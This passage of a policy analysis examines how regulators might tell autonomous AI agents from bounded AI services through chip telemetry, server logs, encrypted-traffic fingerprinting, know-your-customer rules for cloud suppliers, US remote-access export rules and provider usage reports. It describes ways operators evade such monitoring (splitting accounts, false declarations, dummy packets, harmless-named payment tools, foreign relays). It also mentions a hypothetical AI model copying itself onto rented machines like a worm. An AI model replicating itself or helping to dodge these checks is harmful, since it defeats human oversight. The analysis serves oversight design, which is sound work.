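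Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment and Kimpson's each used one external probe on one chip, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for a building with tens of thousands of chips. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably need to monitor continuously on site and protect the probes against tampering.

### No label for agents

Suppose that all these problems have been solved and a detector identifies every workload correctly. For the two companies, it would give these answers:

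| What the chip is being used for | Correct label | Is an agent running? |
|---|---|---|
| Translating contracts | Inference | No |
| Running the shop for months | Inference | Yes |
| Fine-tuning the model on legal texts | Training | No |
| Fine-tuning the model on long business tasks | Training | Not necessarily |

Every row is labeled correctly, but the labels don't help a regulator find the agent. More accurate detectors wouldn't change this, because they would still sort work into categories that don't separate agents from services.

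In an agent loop, the GPU only generates text. Other software, usually on ordinary processors and often on another company's computers, sends the email or changes the price. The GPU does the same kind of arithmetic whether the tokens form a translated clause or an order to a wholesaler. Permissions do a lot to determine what an agent can do, but they don't affect the GPU's power draw.

Large providers also process requests from many customers together, so a single chip may be translating a contract and running a shop in the same second. Its power draw reflects all of this work combined, which makes it hard to work out what each customer was doing. Rahman and Tajdari mention inference for many users at once as a gap in their data.

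Telemetry from a chip rented by one company is more promising for detecting agents. An agent may leave the chip idle while waiting for a web page or an email, then resume with a slightly longer history to read. Rahman and Tajdari's statistics already include the share of time a chip is idle and how often it switches between busy and idle. Someone could record a few hundred agents and train a detector to recognize this pattern. But a person chatting with a model also leaves pauses, and when an operator runs several agents on one chip, some can use it while others wait. The provider's server records would show the timing of each request much more directly.

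### Reinforcement learning and short updates

Telemetry might still detect when a company is training a model to be a better agent, since reinforcement learning (RL) changes the weights. But neither of the two main collections of recordings appears to contain agentic RL. Rahman and Tajdari describe their 867 training runs as supervised training, two ways of training across several chips, a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning called LoRA, and disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only fine-tuning.

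The gap matters because agentic RL looks different from either. Each step combines a long stretch of attempts, which is inference, with a short burst of weight updates. DeepSWE's run averaged one step every 43 minutes. Even if every attempt had filled its 64,000-token context, training on one step's attempts would have taken about five or six minutes with the chips at 30% of peak speed, or perhaps up to ten with attention included. Most of each step must have been spent generating attempts, running tools and waiting.

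A five-second recording at a random moment would therefore usually contain no update, and "inference" would be the correct label for it. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed their experiment so that every training recording includes at least one complete update.

Continuous monitoring should work much better. Several minutes of backward passes in every 43 minutes are easy to detect, and they involve the same arithmetic as other training. But some RL systems use one group of chips for the attempts and another for the updates. The first group never runs a backward pass, so a regulator would need readings from both groups to recognize that the whole system is doing training.

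Detecting a post-training run would help enforce a limit on such training, but the alarm would be the same whether a company was teaching a model to run a shop or to solve equations.

### Whether the boundary will last

All these detectors depend on training and inference remaining separate activities. Inference scaling weakens that distinction by moving some of the computation that makes a system more capable from training to deployment. Ansari lists this shift among the ways around compute thresholds. *Beyond Training* adds that inference scaling sometimes uses about as much compute as a small training run. If capability increasingly comes from inference, a regulator who watches only for training will miss a growing share of the computation that produces it.

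Training should remain physically distinguishable from inference for longer than the distinction matters in practice. As long as models learn through backward passes, changing their weights will take extra computation that a good sensor could detect. Kimpson's monitor flagged a training run even when the software discarded every update, so the signal comes from the computation, not from any lasting change to the model.

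But detecting training may not remain a useful way to tell agents from services. If operators let agents keep learning as they work, as Osogami expects some to do, training will continue for as long as the agents are in use. A translation service that adjusts its weights every night using its customers' corrections would produce the same mixture of inference and training. The shop agent can also learn a good deal by writing notes and rereading them weeks later, which no training detector would register because the weights stay the same.

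## Whether server records can tell an agent from other uses

A company that serves a model to customers can learn much more about how it is used from server logs than from its chips' power draw. The software that receives requests and schedules them on the GPUs can log which account sent each request, when it arrived and how many tokens went in and out. Agents leave a recognizable pattern in these logs, which engineers have measured closely to make agents faster and cheaper to run. The pattern shows that a program is calling a model in a loop and using tools, but a bounded service can do that too.

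### What an agent session looks like

A model keeps no state between requests, so an agent's software has to send the context again at every turn. *AgentServe* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) divides the resulting work into three phases. The first request contains long instructions and descriptions of the tools, which take the model a while to process. Each later request repeats all of that and adds a tool's result. The model's outputs in between are usually short, often just the next tool call.

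*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), the largest record of everyday use, covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In a typical call, the model received about 119,000 tokens that it had already processed and 875 new ones, and wrote 214. Each instruction from a developer led to an average of 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. A few long jobs account for much of this, since at least half of the instructions needed no more than two tool calls. A person's message triggered about one in nine model calls, and a tool's result triggered the rest.

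The context grows by different amounts in different tasks. *SAGA* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) says it grows from 2,000–4,000 tokens to 16,000–128,000 in complex tasks. These figures come from a paper on "embodied persuasive agents", not from measurements of the programming and web-browsing agents in *SAGA*'s own experiments. In *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026), programming agents began with tens of thousands of tokens and then added hundreds at a time, though the length of their outputs varied widely.

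The agent waits for its tools between turns. Guo and colleagues report a median wait of 45 milliseconds for file operations and 850 milliseconds for web requests, but the slowest 1% of web requests took at least 45 seconds.

### Prefix caching

If the model had to reprocess the whole context at every turn, agents would be very slow. When a model reads a token, it calculates intermediate values that it uses again for every later token. Serving software can keep these values in memory, in a key-value (KV) cache. With prefix caching, the software reuses the stored values when a new request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, so the GPU processes only the remaining tokens.

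*Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on one AMD chip. With 21,600 tokens of context, the model read the input in about 2 seconds without the cache and 0.15 seconds with it.

The cache-hit rate is the share of input tokens that the software finds in the cache:

hit rate = cached tokens / (cached tokens + newly processed tokens)

For the typical call in Zhu and colleagues' data, this rate is 119,000 / 119,875, or 99.3%. Over all calls it was lower, at 95.7%, because stored values sometimes disappear before the next request and the model must then process everything again.

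Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured rates of 84.6% to 99.5% in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*. They ran two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, in Claude Code on five sets of tasks: preparing data, answering questions about data, general assistance, programming and command-line work. Rates vary between applications, and *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also found rates as high as 99%.

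Caching makes agents easier to spot because the software has to recognize that a request continues an earlier one. That partly solves the problem of working out which requests belong to the same task when counting inference, and nobody has to read the text. But requests from different users can also match at the start, because everyone who uses the same programming agent may begin with the same long instructions. Yuan and colleagues gave each agent its own API key to be sure of grouping its requests correctly.

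A low hit rate doesn't rule out an agent either. Yuan and colleagues raised the number of command-line agents on one server from 15 to 20 without changing the kind of work they did. The GPUs ran out of memory for stored contexts, and the hit rate fell from 99% to 17%.

### Model time and tool time

While a tool runs, most of the agent's work moves to ordinary processors (CPUs). Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, timed several systems on two machines, using models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their results and two others show how much the split depends on the task:

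| Measured by | Models and tasks | Share of time spent on tools |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude and GPT models; everyday programming | 60% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B; the five sets of tasks above | 2–29% |
| Raj and colleagues | Programming problems | 25–38% on one machine, up to 65% on the other |
| Raj and colleagues | Chemistry, with large molecules | 85–88% |
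| Raj and colleagues | Searching documents to answer questions | Up to 89% |
| Raj and colleagues | Mathematics problems with an online calculator | About 12–23% |

Both programming rows in the middle of the table come from benchmarks, while Zhu and colleagues recorded developers' real projects, where some commands run for a long time. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of their tool calls but 85% of the tool time. Hardware also affects the share of time spent on tools. Raj and colleagues' programming agent spent up to 65% of its time on tools when it ran on a machine with a faster GPU, because the model finished sooner while the tools took about as long.

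Heavy CPU use is therefore poor evidence of an agent. The document search had the highest CPU share in the table, but it is a service, because ordinary code, not the model, decided what it did next, and it stopped after searching once and answering.

CPUs also do some work for the model itself. At every turn, the serving software must convert the full text into tokens again before it can check the cache. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which this conversion took up to about 80% of the wait for the first new token when contexts were long and many requests arrived together. But the amount of work depends on the length of the text, so a long chat with a person would have a similar effect.

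### Who can observe what

The evidence is spread over several places, and often over several companies:

| Source of the record | What it can contain | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Power draw, memory use, idle time | Which customer caused the activity |
| Serving software | Arrival times, tokens in and out, cache hits | What the customer's software does with the output |
| Model provider | All of the above, plus accounts, bills and any text it keeps | Permissions and approvals in the customer's software |
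| Cloud host | Machines rented, CPU and GPU use, network traffic | Normally the text, and which activity belongs to which task |
| Network | Packet sizes, timing, addresses | The text, if encrypted |
| Operator's own computer | Which program contacted a model and what it started next | Agents in virtual machines or entirely in the cloud |

The last row comes from *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of agents that employees run without their company's permission. One of its suggestions is to watch for a program that looks up a model provider's address and then opens a command line. An employer can do this on computers it controls, but a regulator usually doesn't have that control.

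An agent's requests have a measurable effect at chip level. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) finds that a request with 68,000 input tokens, typical of an agent, takes 13 times as much energy as one with 5,000, or 4.8 times as much with caching. But the extra energy comes from the length of the input, so a single question about a very long document would also take more energy.

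On a shared server, other customers' requests hide the effect. If the shop agent spread its 25 million tokens over six months, it would use about 0.03% of the capacity of one H100 running at full speed.

### Recognizing agents in encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the text of a message but not its size or timing. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, tested how much an eavesdropper could learn from size and timing alone. Their classifier, AgentPrint, counted the packets and bytes that passed between a user and an online agent in short intervals. It identified which of 50 known agents produced the traffic with 86.7% accuracy, and sorted traffic into five kinds of agent behaviour with 94.1% accuracy.

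These figures come from favourable conditions. The researchers wrote prompts that would make each agent use its main functions, because an email-writing agent that answers a casual question about health produces much the same traffic as any chatbot. When the test included agents missing from the training data, typical F1 scores fell from above 0.85 to somewhat above 0.80. An operator could also disguise the traffic by adding dummy packets or sending data in batches, though this would slow it somewhat.

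AgentPrint also needs traffic between a person and an agent. But the shop agent runs for months without anyone watching, and most of its traffic would be between the operator's server and the model provider.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) comes closer to that case by studying traffic from several agents working together. It tests whether an observer can infer the agents' task, the category of a prompt and the model in use. *Detecting Shadow AI* gives its accuracy at identifying the model as 97.7%, averaged so that each model counts equally. The benchmark paper also warns, based on earlier research on recognizing websites, that laboratory results may not carry over to real networks.

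Serving software can classify requests. AgentServe sorts them into long first readings, short continuations and outputs so that one agent doesn't hold up another. SAGA predicts an agent's next step from its stream of requests, with 87% accuracy after 30 tasks by the same type of agent. For example, it can learn that an agent usually edits a file after reading it, but the prediction doesn't depend on why the operator wants the file changed.

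Each of these classifiers identifies a known product, a model, a task or a phase of work. None was tested on telling open-ended agents from bounded services that use the same loop.

### From pattern to purpose

Request records distinguish the two companies that rent the 100-billion-parameter model, which chip telemetry could not do. The translation company's requests are independent of each other, while the shop company's form a long chain.

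But these two companies are especially easy to tell apart. Suppose a third company runs a service that uses the same model to fix bugs in customers' programs and stops when the tests pass. Its records would show a long context, small additions to that context, short outputs, and pauses while tools run. If somebody gave the same software the goal of developing a product and finding customers for it, the records could look the same for hours.

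The number of turns is not a reliable guide either. The longest run in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, at 786 turns, was a bounded data task in which Gemma4-31B, with its reasoning mode off, kept trying and failing to edit files. Across that set of tasks, 95.4% of the model's 2,757 edits failed.

The shop agent may even look less like an agent than the repair service does. Its software keeps only the last 30,000 tokens of history. Past that limit, it drops old text at every turn, so the new request stops matching the cached one soon after the opening instructions. Unless the software drops text in large blocks, most of each request counts as new and the cache hit rate is low. A service that translates a book page by page, resending the earlier pages to keep the wording consistent, would have a growing context and a very high hit rate.

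Timing gives some evidence about whether a person is involved. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median wait for a developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, while 90% of tool calls finished within 14 seconds. A session that runs for days with only short gaps probably has nobody typing, but that doesn't show it is an agent, because a program that translates documents overnight has nobody typing either.

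To tell an open-ended agent from a bounded service, a regulator would need to know four more things.

**The goal.** Token counts are the same whatever the instructions tell the agent to achieve.

**Permissions.** A request usually lists the tools the model may call, so a provider could extract something close to the list of actions that Osogami wants operators to submit. However, the operator's software still determines whether a call is carried out. The most common tool in both Claude Code and Codex runs whatever command the model writes, so a provider can learn almost nothing about what the agent did from a record of the tool's use that omits the command's text.

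**Human approval.** People approve payments in the operator's software, so the provider's records show only a pause before the next request. A slow website can cause the same pause. Zhu and colleagues suspect that waiting for approval explains some of the longest delays around commands, but they can't confirm it from their timings.

Server records help most with duration, because a provider can see that an account has been active for weeks. But it can't tell from this whether one agent has been pursuing one goal or a company has been running thousands of short jobs. Any stopping point for the agent is set in its instructions or in the operator's contract with its own customer.

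The model provider is best placed to find these facts. The goal and the list of tools pass through its servers as text, and it can require customers to disclose the rest as a condition of service. A cloud host that only rents out machines normally has neither the text nor a log of requests, so it would have to ask its customers what they are running.

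## Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to question their customers to prevent money laundering. Researchers have proposed similar rules for cloud companies, and in November 2026 the United States added a version to its export controls. The people who designed these rules mostly wanted to find large training runs and Chinese companies, not AI agents.

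### How a check works

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted the banks' procedure to companies that rent out AI chips. A provider would go through these steps:

1. The provider identifies the customer. It collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, address, tax number and list of directors, and checks them against government registries.
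2. It finds the real owners, because a shell company can have perfectly good papers. This means anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it.
3. It assesses the risk. It asks in general terms what the computing is for and looks for warning signs, such as unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than the leading models need.
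4. It keeps records of what it provided or refused, and watches whether the customer's usage still fits the stated purpose.
5. It reports customers who match a high-risk profile to the government.
6. It refuses customers whom the law excludes, and cuts off existing ones if necessary.

The last step is a big advantage of renting chips over selling them, because a cloud company can end a customer's access at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They also thought a ban would push those customers towards suppliers outside American oversight.

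The full procedure would apply only to very large customers. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold of roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4. Providers already charge by the chip-hour, so they can convert a bill into an estimate of total operations and begin the checks before a customer reaches the threshold. Inference was outside the paper's scope and appears mainly in a warning sign, when a customer who claims to be running a model has usage that looks like training.

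Egan and Heim do discuss agents in one footnote, where they imagine an AI model that spreads like a computer worm and acquires more computing to copy itself. They wanted providers to check that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. The first two steps would make such copying harder. But a model that copied itself onto a few rented machines would stay far below the threshold, so this check would have to apply to small customers too.

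### Four roles for the company in the middle

A cloud company is an intermediary between AI companies and the government, as an airline is when it checks passengers' identities and refuses to board some of them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for the cloud company. As a *securer*, it protects model weights and customers' data from theft. As a *record keeper*, it stores basic information about who used how much computing. As a *verifier*, it checks customers' identities and some of their claims, for example that a training run stayed below a legal threshold. As an *enforcer*, it limits or ends the access of customers who break the rules.

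Record keeping would help with agents mainly after something had gone wrong. If the shop agent cheated its suppliers, the records could connect the machines it ran on to a company and its owners.

Heim and colleagues conclude that cloud providers can probably use information they already have to determine a workload's type, such as training or inference, and how much computation it uses. These facts alone don't distinguish the translation service from the shop agent. More detailed facts, such as what data a customer trained on, are harder to verify because doing so requires access to the customer's code and data. Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

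Heim and colleagues do not count companies that only offer ready-made models as compute providers, although they think the four roles could be useful for those companies too. The exclusion makes sense for a scheme about training, but in a scheme about agents it leaves out the suppliers that know the most.

### What three kinds of supplier know

The shop company could rent bare machines and install an open-weight model on them, send requests to somebody else's model through an API, or pay a company to host the whole agent. These three kinds of supplier would know very different things about the shop.

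| Supplier | What it knows about the use | What it normally can't see | What it can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents bare machines | Number and type of chips, how they are connected, hours of use, network traffic | Instructions, tools and output | Whole machines |
| Serves a model through an interface | Instructions, tools offered to the model, timing and size of requests | Whether the customer's software carries out an action, and who approves it | An account or an access key |
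| Hosts complete agents | All of the above, plus permissions, approvals, stored notes and completed actions | What happens later in other companies' systems | One agent, or one of its permissions |

Only the agent host would know whether a person approved each payment, because the agent loop runs on the host's computers. The host could also stop the payments while letting the agent continue to answer email.

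A regulator would therefore learn most from agent hosts. But if only agent hosts had to question their customers, an operator with something to hide could rent bare machines instead. Applying the rules only to companies that rent out machines would leave the questioning to the suppliers least able to check the answers.

An agent host may buy access to a model from a provider that rents its chips from a cloud company, in which case the cloud company knows only the model provider. Egan and Heim propose that compute providers look into customers who sublet their computing, but resellers can make this difficult. Jiang (2026) reports in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that China's security ministry cautioned developers about grey-market platforms that relay requests to foreign models. The ministry was concerned about privacy and illicit trade in data. Relays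 also complicate KYC, because the model provider has the relay on file as its customer and may know nothing about the actual user.

### US rules from 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained a highly capable model. The proposal followed from Executive Order 14110, and the department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A foreign customer who only ran agents would have had to prove its identity but would not have triggered the reporting duty, which applied to training.

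Export controls had a related gap. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, did not consider cloud computing an export. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to give BIS power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In mid-November, NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported that the Senate had not yet passed the bill.

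The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then went ahead without it. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in certain countries. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a summary by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney.

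The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, in one data centre or in several that work as a unit.

The know-your-customer requirements apply throughout the supply chain. Chip suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers belong to companies in the listed countries, and data centres must check who owns their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and that a refusal to answer is a warning sign. The rule also covers chips that are already installed. National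 Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs permission if it later begins to supply a covered customer above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence.

This rule covers inference as well as training. The threshold is based on how much computing a customer can use for either purpose, and BIS mentions both. According to Jones Day, a licence is also required when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries.

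The rule makes one exception based on what the computing is for. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things. This is quite close to Drexler's idea of a bounded service. But the exemption excludes systems that generate new content, so neither a translation service nor the shop agent qualifies. If each company rented a thousand H100s, both would need licensed suppliers if they were Chinese, but not if they were American.

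In early December 2026 the main measures stood as follows:

| Measure | Status | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal on foreign cloud customers, January 2024 | Not final when its executive order was revoked | Identity checks only |
| Export rule on chips for China, January 2026 | Issued; buyers' KYC is a condition for licences | Covers unauthorized remote access |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January 2026; not through the Senate by mid-November | Would let BIS regulate remote access |
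| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | In force; open for comments until 19 January 2027 | Covered above the capacity threshold |
| AI Overwatch Act | Cleared for inclusion in the annual defence bill, but not yet law | Would restrict Chinese AI companies' remote access to chips |

The January export rule appeared in the Federal Register (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the comment deadline, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports on the defence bill.

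The legal basis of the November rule is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had advised for years that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. The firm adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. BIS now claims that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023. The AI Overwatch Act might settle the question for the future, depending on its final wording.

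### Why volume finds fleets and misses agents

Egan and Heim's threshold and the November rule both start from the amount of computing. For agents, the arithmetic is discouraging. Take a model with 49 billion active parameters, and an agent that makes it generate 50 tokens a second without a pause for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds:

2 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰ × 50 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

An operator would need about 65,000 such agents to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. Reading also uses compute, and in the typical programming call that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the model read about four new tokens for every one it wrote. At that ratio, still leaving out attention, about 13,000 agents would be enough. Few agents handle this many tokens, however. One of these agents would get through the shop agent's 25 million tokens in less than six days.

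A volume threshold would therefore flag large fleets of agents, which may well be worth flagging, since thousands of copies can do things that one copy can't. It would also flag popular services. A chatbot on the same model would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year if 100 million people each received about 2,800 tokens (a few pages of text) a day.

If a government lowered the threshold enough to catch one agent that runs all year, it would also catch almost everyone who rents an AI chip for a week. The threshold would have to be 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a single H100 at full speed performs that many operations in less than two days.

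Estimates based on chip-hours would be higher because they include idle time. If the operator reserves a server with eight H100s for its one agent, a year's rental at the chips' full speed amounts to 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. This is more than a thousand times what the agent used to generate text, but only 2.5% of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The November rule measures capacity rather than total use, but the result is similar. At a tenth of their peak speed, 760 H100s could generate text for about 15,000 of these agents at once. A covered company with a few dozen agents would be far below the threshold.

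### What a rule for agents would have to ask

A KYC rule meant to identify AI agents would need a different trigger. When a customer opens an account, the supplier could ask whether the system will take actions outside the customer's own computers without a person approving them. Most translation companies could answer no and face no further questions.

A regulator would learn more from even an unreliable answer than from the amount of computing a customer uses. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 companies run agents. If 80 of those 100 answer truthfully and 1% of the other 9,900 say yes by mistake, the resulting list has 179 companies, and 45% of them run agents, compared with 1% of all customers. However, the 20 companies that lied may be the ones that matter most.

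Customers who answer yes would then have to declare three further things.

The first is the agent's purpose, stated precisely enough that the supplier could find it to be false. For example, "buys stock for one online shop and sets its prices" can conflict with what the supplier sees, whereas "business automation" would fit almost any activity. A model provider could compare the declaration with the instructions and tools in a sample of requests, as far as its contracts let it store or read them. A machine host could do little more than check that the customer seems to be running a model rather than training one.

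The customer would also declare how autonomous the agent is. Osogami's list of permitted actions is a good start, and a rule could add a spending limit, a maximum running time and the number of copies. An agent host can read most of this from its own settings. A model provider sees less, but it can withhold output that the agent needs in order to act. For example, it could hold back a request to make a payment until a person confirmed it. This safeguard depends on honest labels, since a customer can give a payment tool a harmless name.

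Finally, the company would name a person who is responsible for the agent and able to stop it. Egan and Heim's checks already cover directors and owners, but a director may not know how to turn the agent off. The supplier could verify the person's identity and occasionally ask them to stop the agent briefly, at a time the supplier chose. A model provider could check that the agent's requests stopped. This test would take little effort and wouldn't require access to the text, though it couldn't reveal a second copy running with another supplier. Requiring a named person would also make it harder for an agent to open an account by itself.

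Suppliers need not treat everyone on the list alike. They could require only these declarations for a program-repair agent that stops when the tests pass, and more closely check an agent that spends money for months without approval.

### Splitting, lying and moving abroad

Customers can lie about their purpose, and Egan and Heim admit that a stated purpose is hard to verify. They suggest looking at the number of chip-hours and how the chips are connected, which tend to differ between kinds of work. This is a reasonable way to identify training, but it mostly can't distinguish a company running agents on bare machines from one running an AI service, because both use their chips for inference. The declaration would still have some value as evidence, since a company that had lied would find it harder to claim after an accident that it had misunderstood the rules.

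Customers can also split their work among several accounts or providers to stay below a threshold, as bank customers have done with large cash payments. Egan and Heim propose that providers look for one company behind several accounts and share information with each other, although antitrust law may limit the sharing. Splitting is much easier with agents than with training, because chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, while 65,000 separate agents can run on 65 unconnected accounts. This is another reason to ask about each agent's permissions, which don't depend on how many accounts the operator has.

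The hardest objection is that an operator can use a supplier in a country without such rules. The United States has more reach than most countries because its export rules apply to American chips abroad. Nvidia has added its own conditions. According to NDTV Profit, it will no longer sell to buyers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, and Eastland reports that it will require many foreign cloud companies to install software that can track where its processors are. Neither condition reveals what the processors are being used for.

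China's plans leave a similar gap. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the country's proposed export controls cover 23 technologies, including AI agents, but that an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said they would not apply to foreigners who use Chinese models through APIs, websites or apps. An American company could run a shop agent on a Chinese model this way, and neither country's export rules would require anyone to ask about it.

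Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, and that strict rules in one country may drive customers to others. Until many countries do adopt it, KYC would work best for agents that need the strongest models, as long as only a few companies serve those models and governments can regulate those companies. It would do much less about agents that can run on a weaker model, because an operator can download such a model and run it on its own hardware, where no provider would check its identity.

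## Usage reporting by model providers

Know-your-customer checks mostly happen when a customer opens an account. After that, the model provider handles every request from the customer's software and already records enough about each one to bill for it. A usage report would turn these records into a regular summary of how customers run agents, for regulators or auditors. Providers could produce much of it today, but the entries that separate an agent from a service depend on what customers declare and how the provider classifies their text.

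### What a provider records

*Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, compares the usage reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented in May 2026. All four meter each request. Anthropic, for example, returns separate counts of the tokens used for input, output, cache writes, cache reads and reasoning before the answer. Providers can link these counts to an account, and often to a project or access key within it. They also have some record of the region, but Ansari points out that this shows where a request arrived and where the provider's software sent it, not which chips processed it.

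The provider has the list of tools in each request and any tool calls the model makes in response. Anthropic and Google cryptographically sign parts of the model's reasoning, and Google also signs tool calls. The provider can detect if the customer's software alters a signed part before sending it back, but outsiders cannot check the signatures.

Safety flags vary the most between companies. Amazon sells a configurable filter, Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers, OpenAI offers a free classifier that customers can call, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm. A count of flagged requests therefore measures something different at each company, so a regulator couldn't sensibly add the four counts together.

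### Two sample reports

Suppose the provider of the 100-billion-parameter model reports every six months on the shop company and the translation company. The token totals below follow from the earlier examples, and most of the other figures are invented.

| Entry | Shop agent | Translation service | Provider's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2,000 | 10,000 | Log |
| Tokens processed | 25 million | 60 million | Log |
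| Reasoning tokens | 600,000 | None | Log |
| Input read from cache | 15% | 2% | Log |
| Region | EU | EU | Log |
| Safety flags | 3 | 0 | Log |
| Charges for the model | $100 | $500 | Bill |
| Tools granted | Email, web search, stock records, price changes, payments | None | Text of requests |
| Tool calls | 1,850 | None | Text of responses |
| Longest time without human input | 9 days | About a minute, for one contract | Estimate from timing and text |
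| Parallel copies | 1 | Up to 30 separate jobs | Declaration, compared with the log |
| Money spent by the system | $14,200 on stock | None | Declaration |
| Approvals | 52 payments proposed, 49 approved | None needed | Declaration |
| Goal and stopping point | Run the shop at a profit, with no end date | Translate one file, then stop | Declaration, compared with the instructions |

The translation company again looks like the bigger customer from the log and the bill alone. The list of tools and the rows below it distinguish the shop agent. But a report on the program-repair service would also show powerful tools and hours of work without a person involved. The clearest difference between that report and the shop agent's would be in the last row, so a useful report should briefly describe the goal as well as give the counts.

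### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed published data of this kind. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in its own product, Claude Code. It could only examine tool calls one at a time for agents that customers had built on its API, because it has no reliable way to link separate requests into a session.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users and the product contributed to it. Anthropic concludes that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

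New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A report that counted only approvals would therefore show less oversight among experienced users, although they may have been watching more actively.

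For the API, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls and had Claude assess each one in context:

- 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

The last figure still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones. Claude scored risk and autonomy separately, from 1 to 10. One group of agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering.

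These numbers are based on tool calls, so an agent that makes thousands of calls counts for much more than one that makes three. Manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, and Anthropic treats its estimates of that involvement as upper bounds. Anthropic also can't tell whether a trade was real or part of a test. It has since analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but these too come from Claude Code, so they don't help link other companies' requests.

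### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a label that stays with one running agent. The provider or host issues it when the agent starts, and the agent's software attaches it to every request to a model, and perhaps also to the agent's emails and purchases. A register links the label to the operator, the agent's permissions and the person who can stop the agent. Anthropic cites a 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues that assesses identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to make agents more visible.

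Identifiers would help link requests. The shop agent's 2,000 requests would appear as a single six-month run, while the 10,000 translations would remain separate jobs. Two copies of an agent that share an access key would appear as two agents. If an agent used models from two providers, a regulator could combine their reports. A wholesaler whom the shop agent had cheated could also report the agent's identifier without knowing which model it used.

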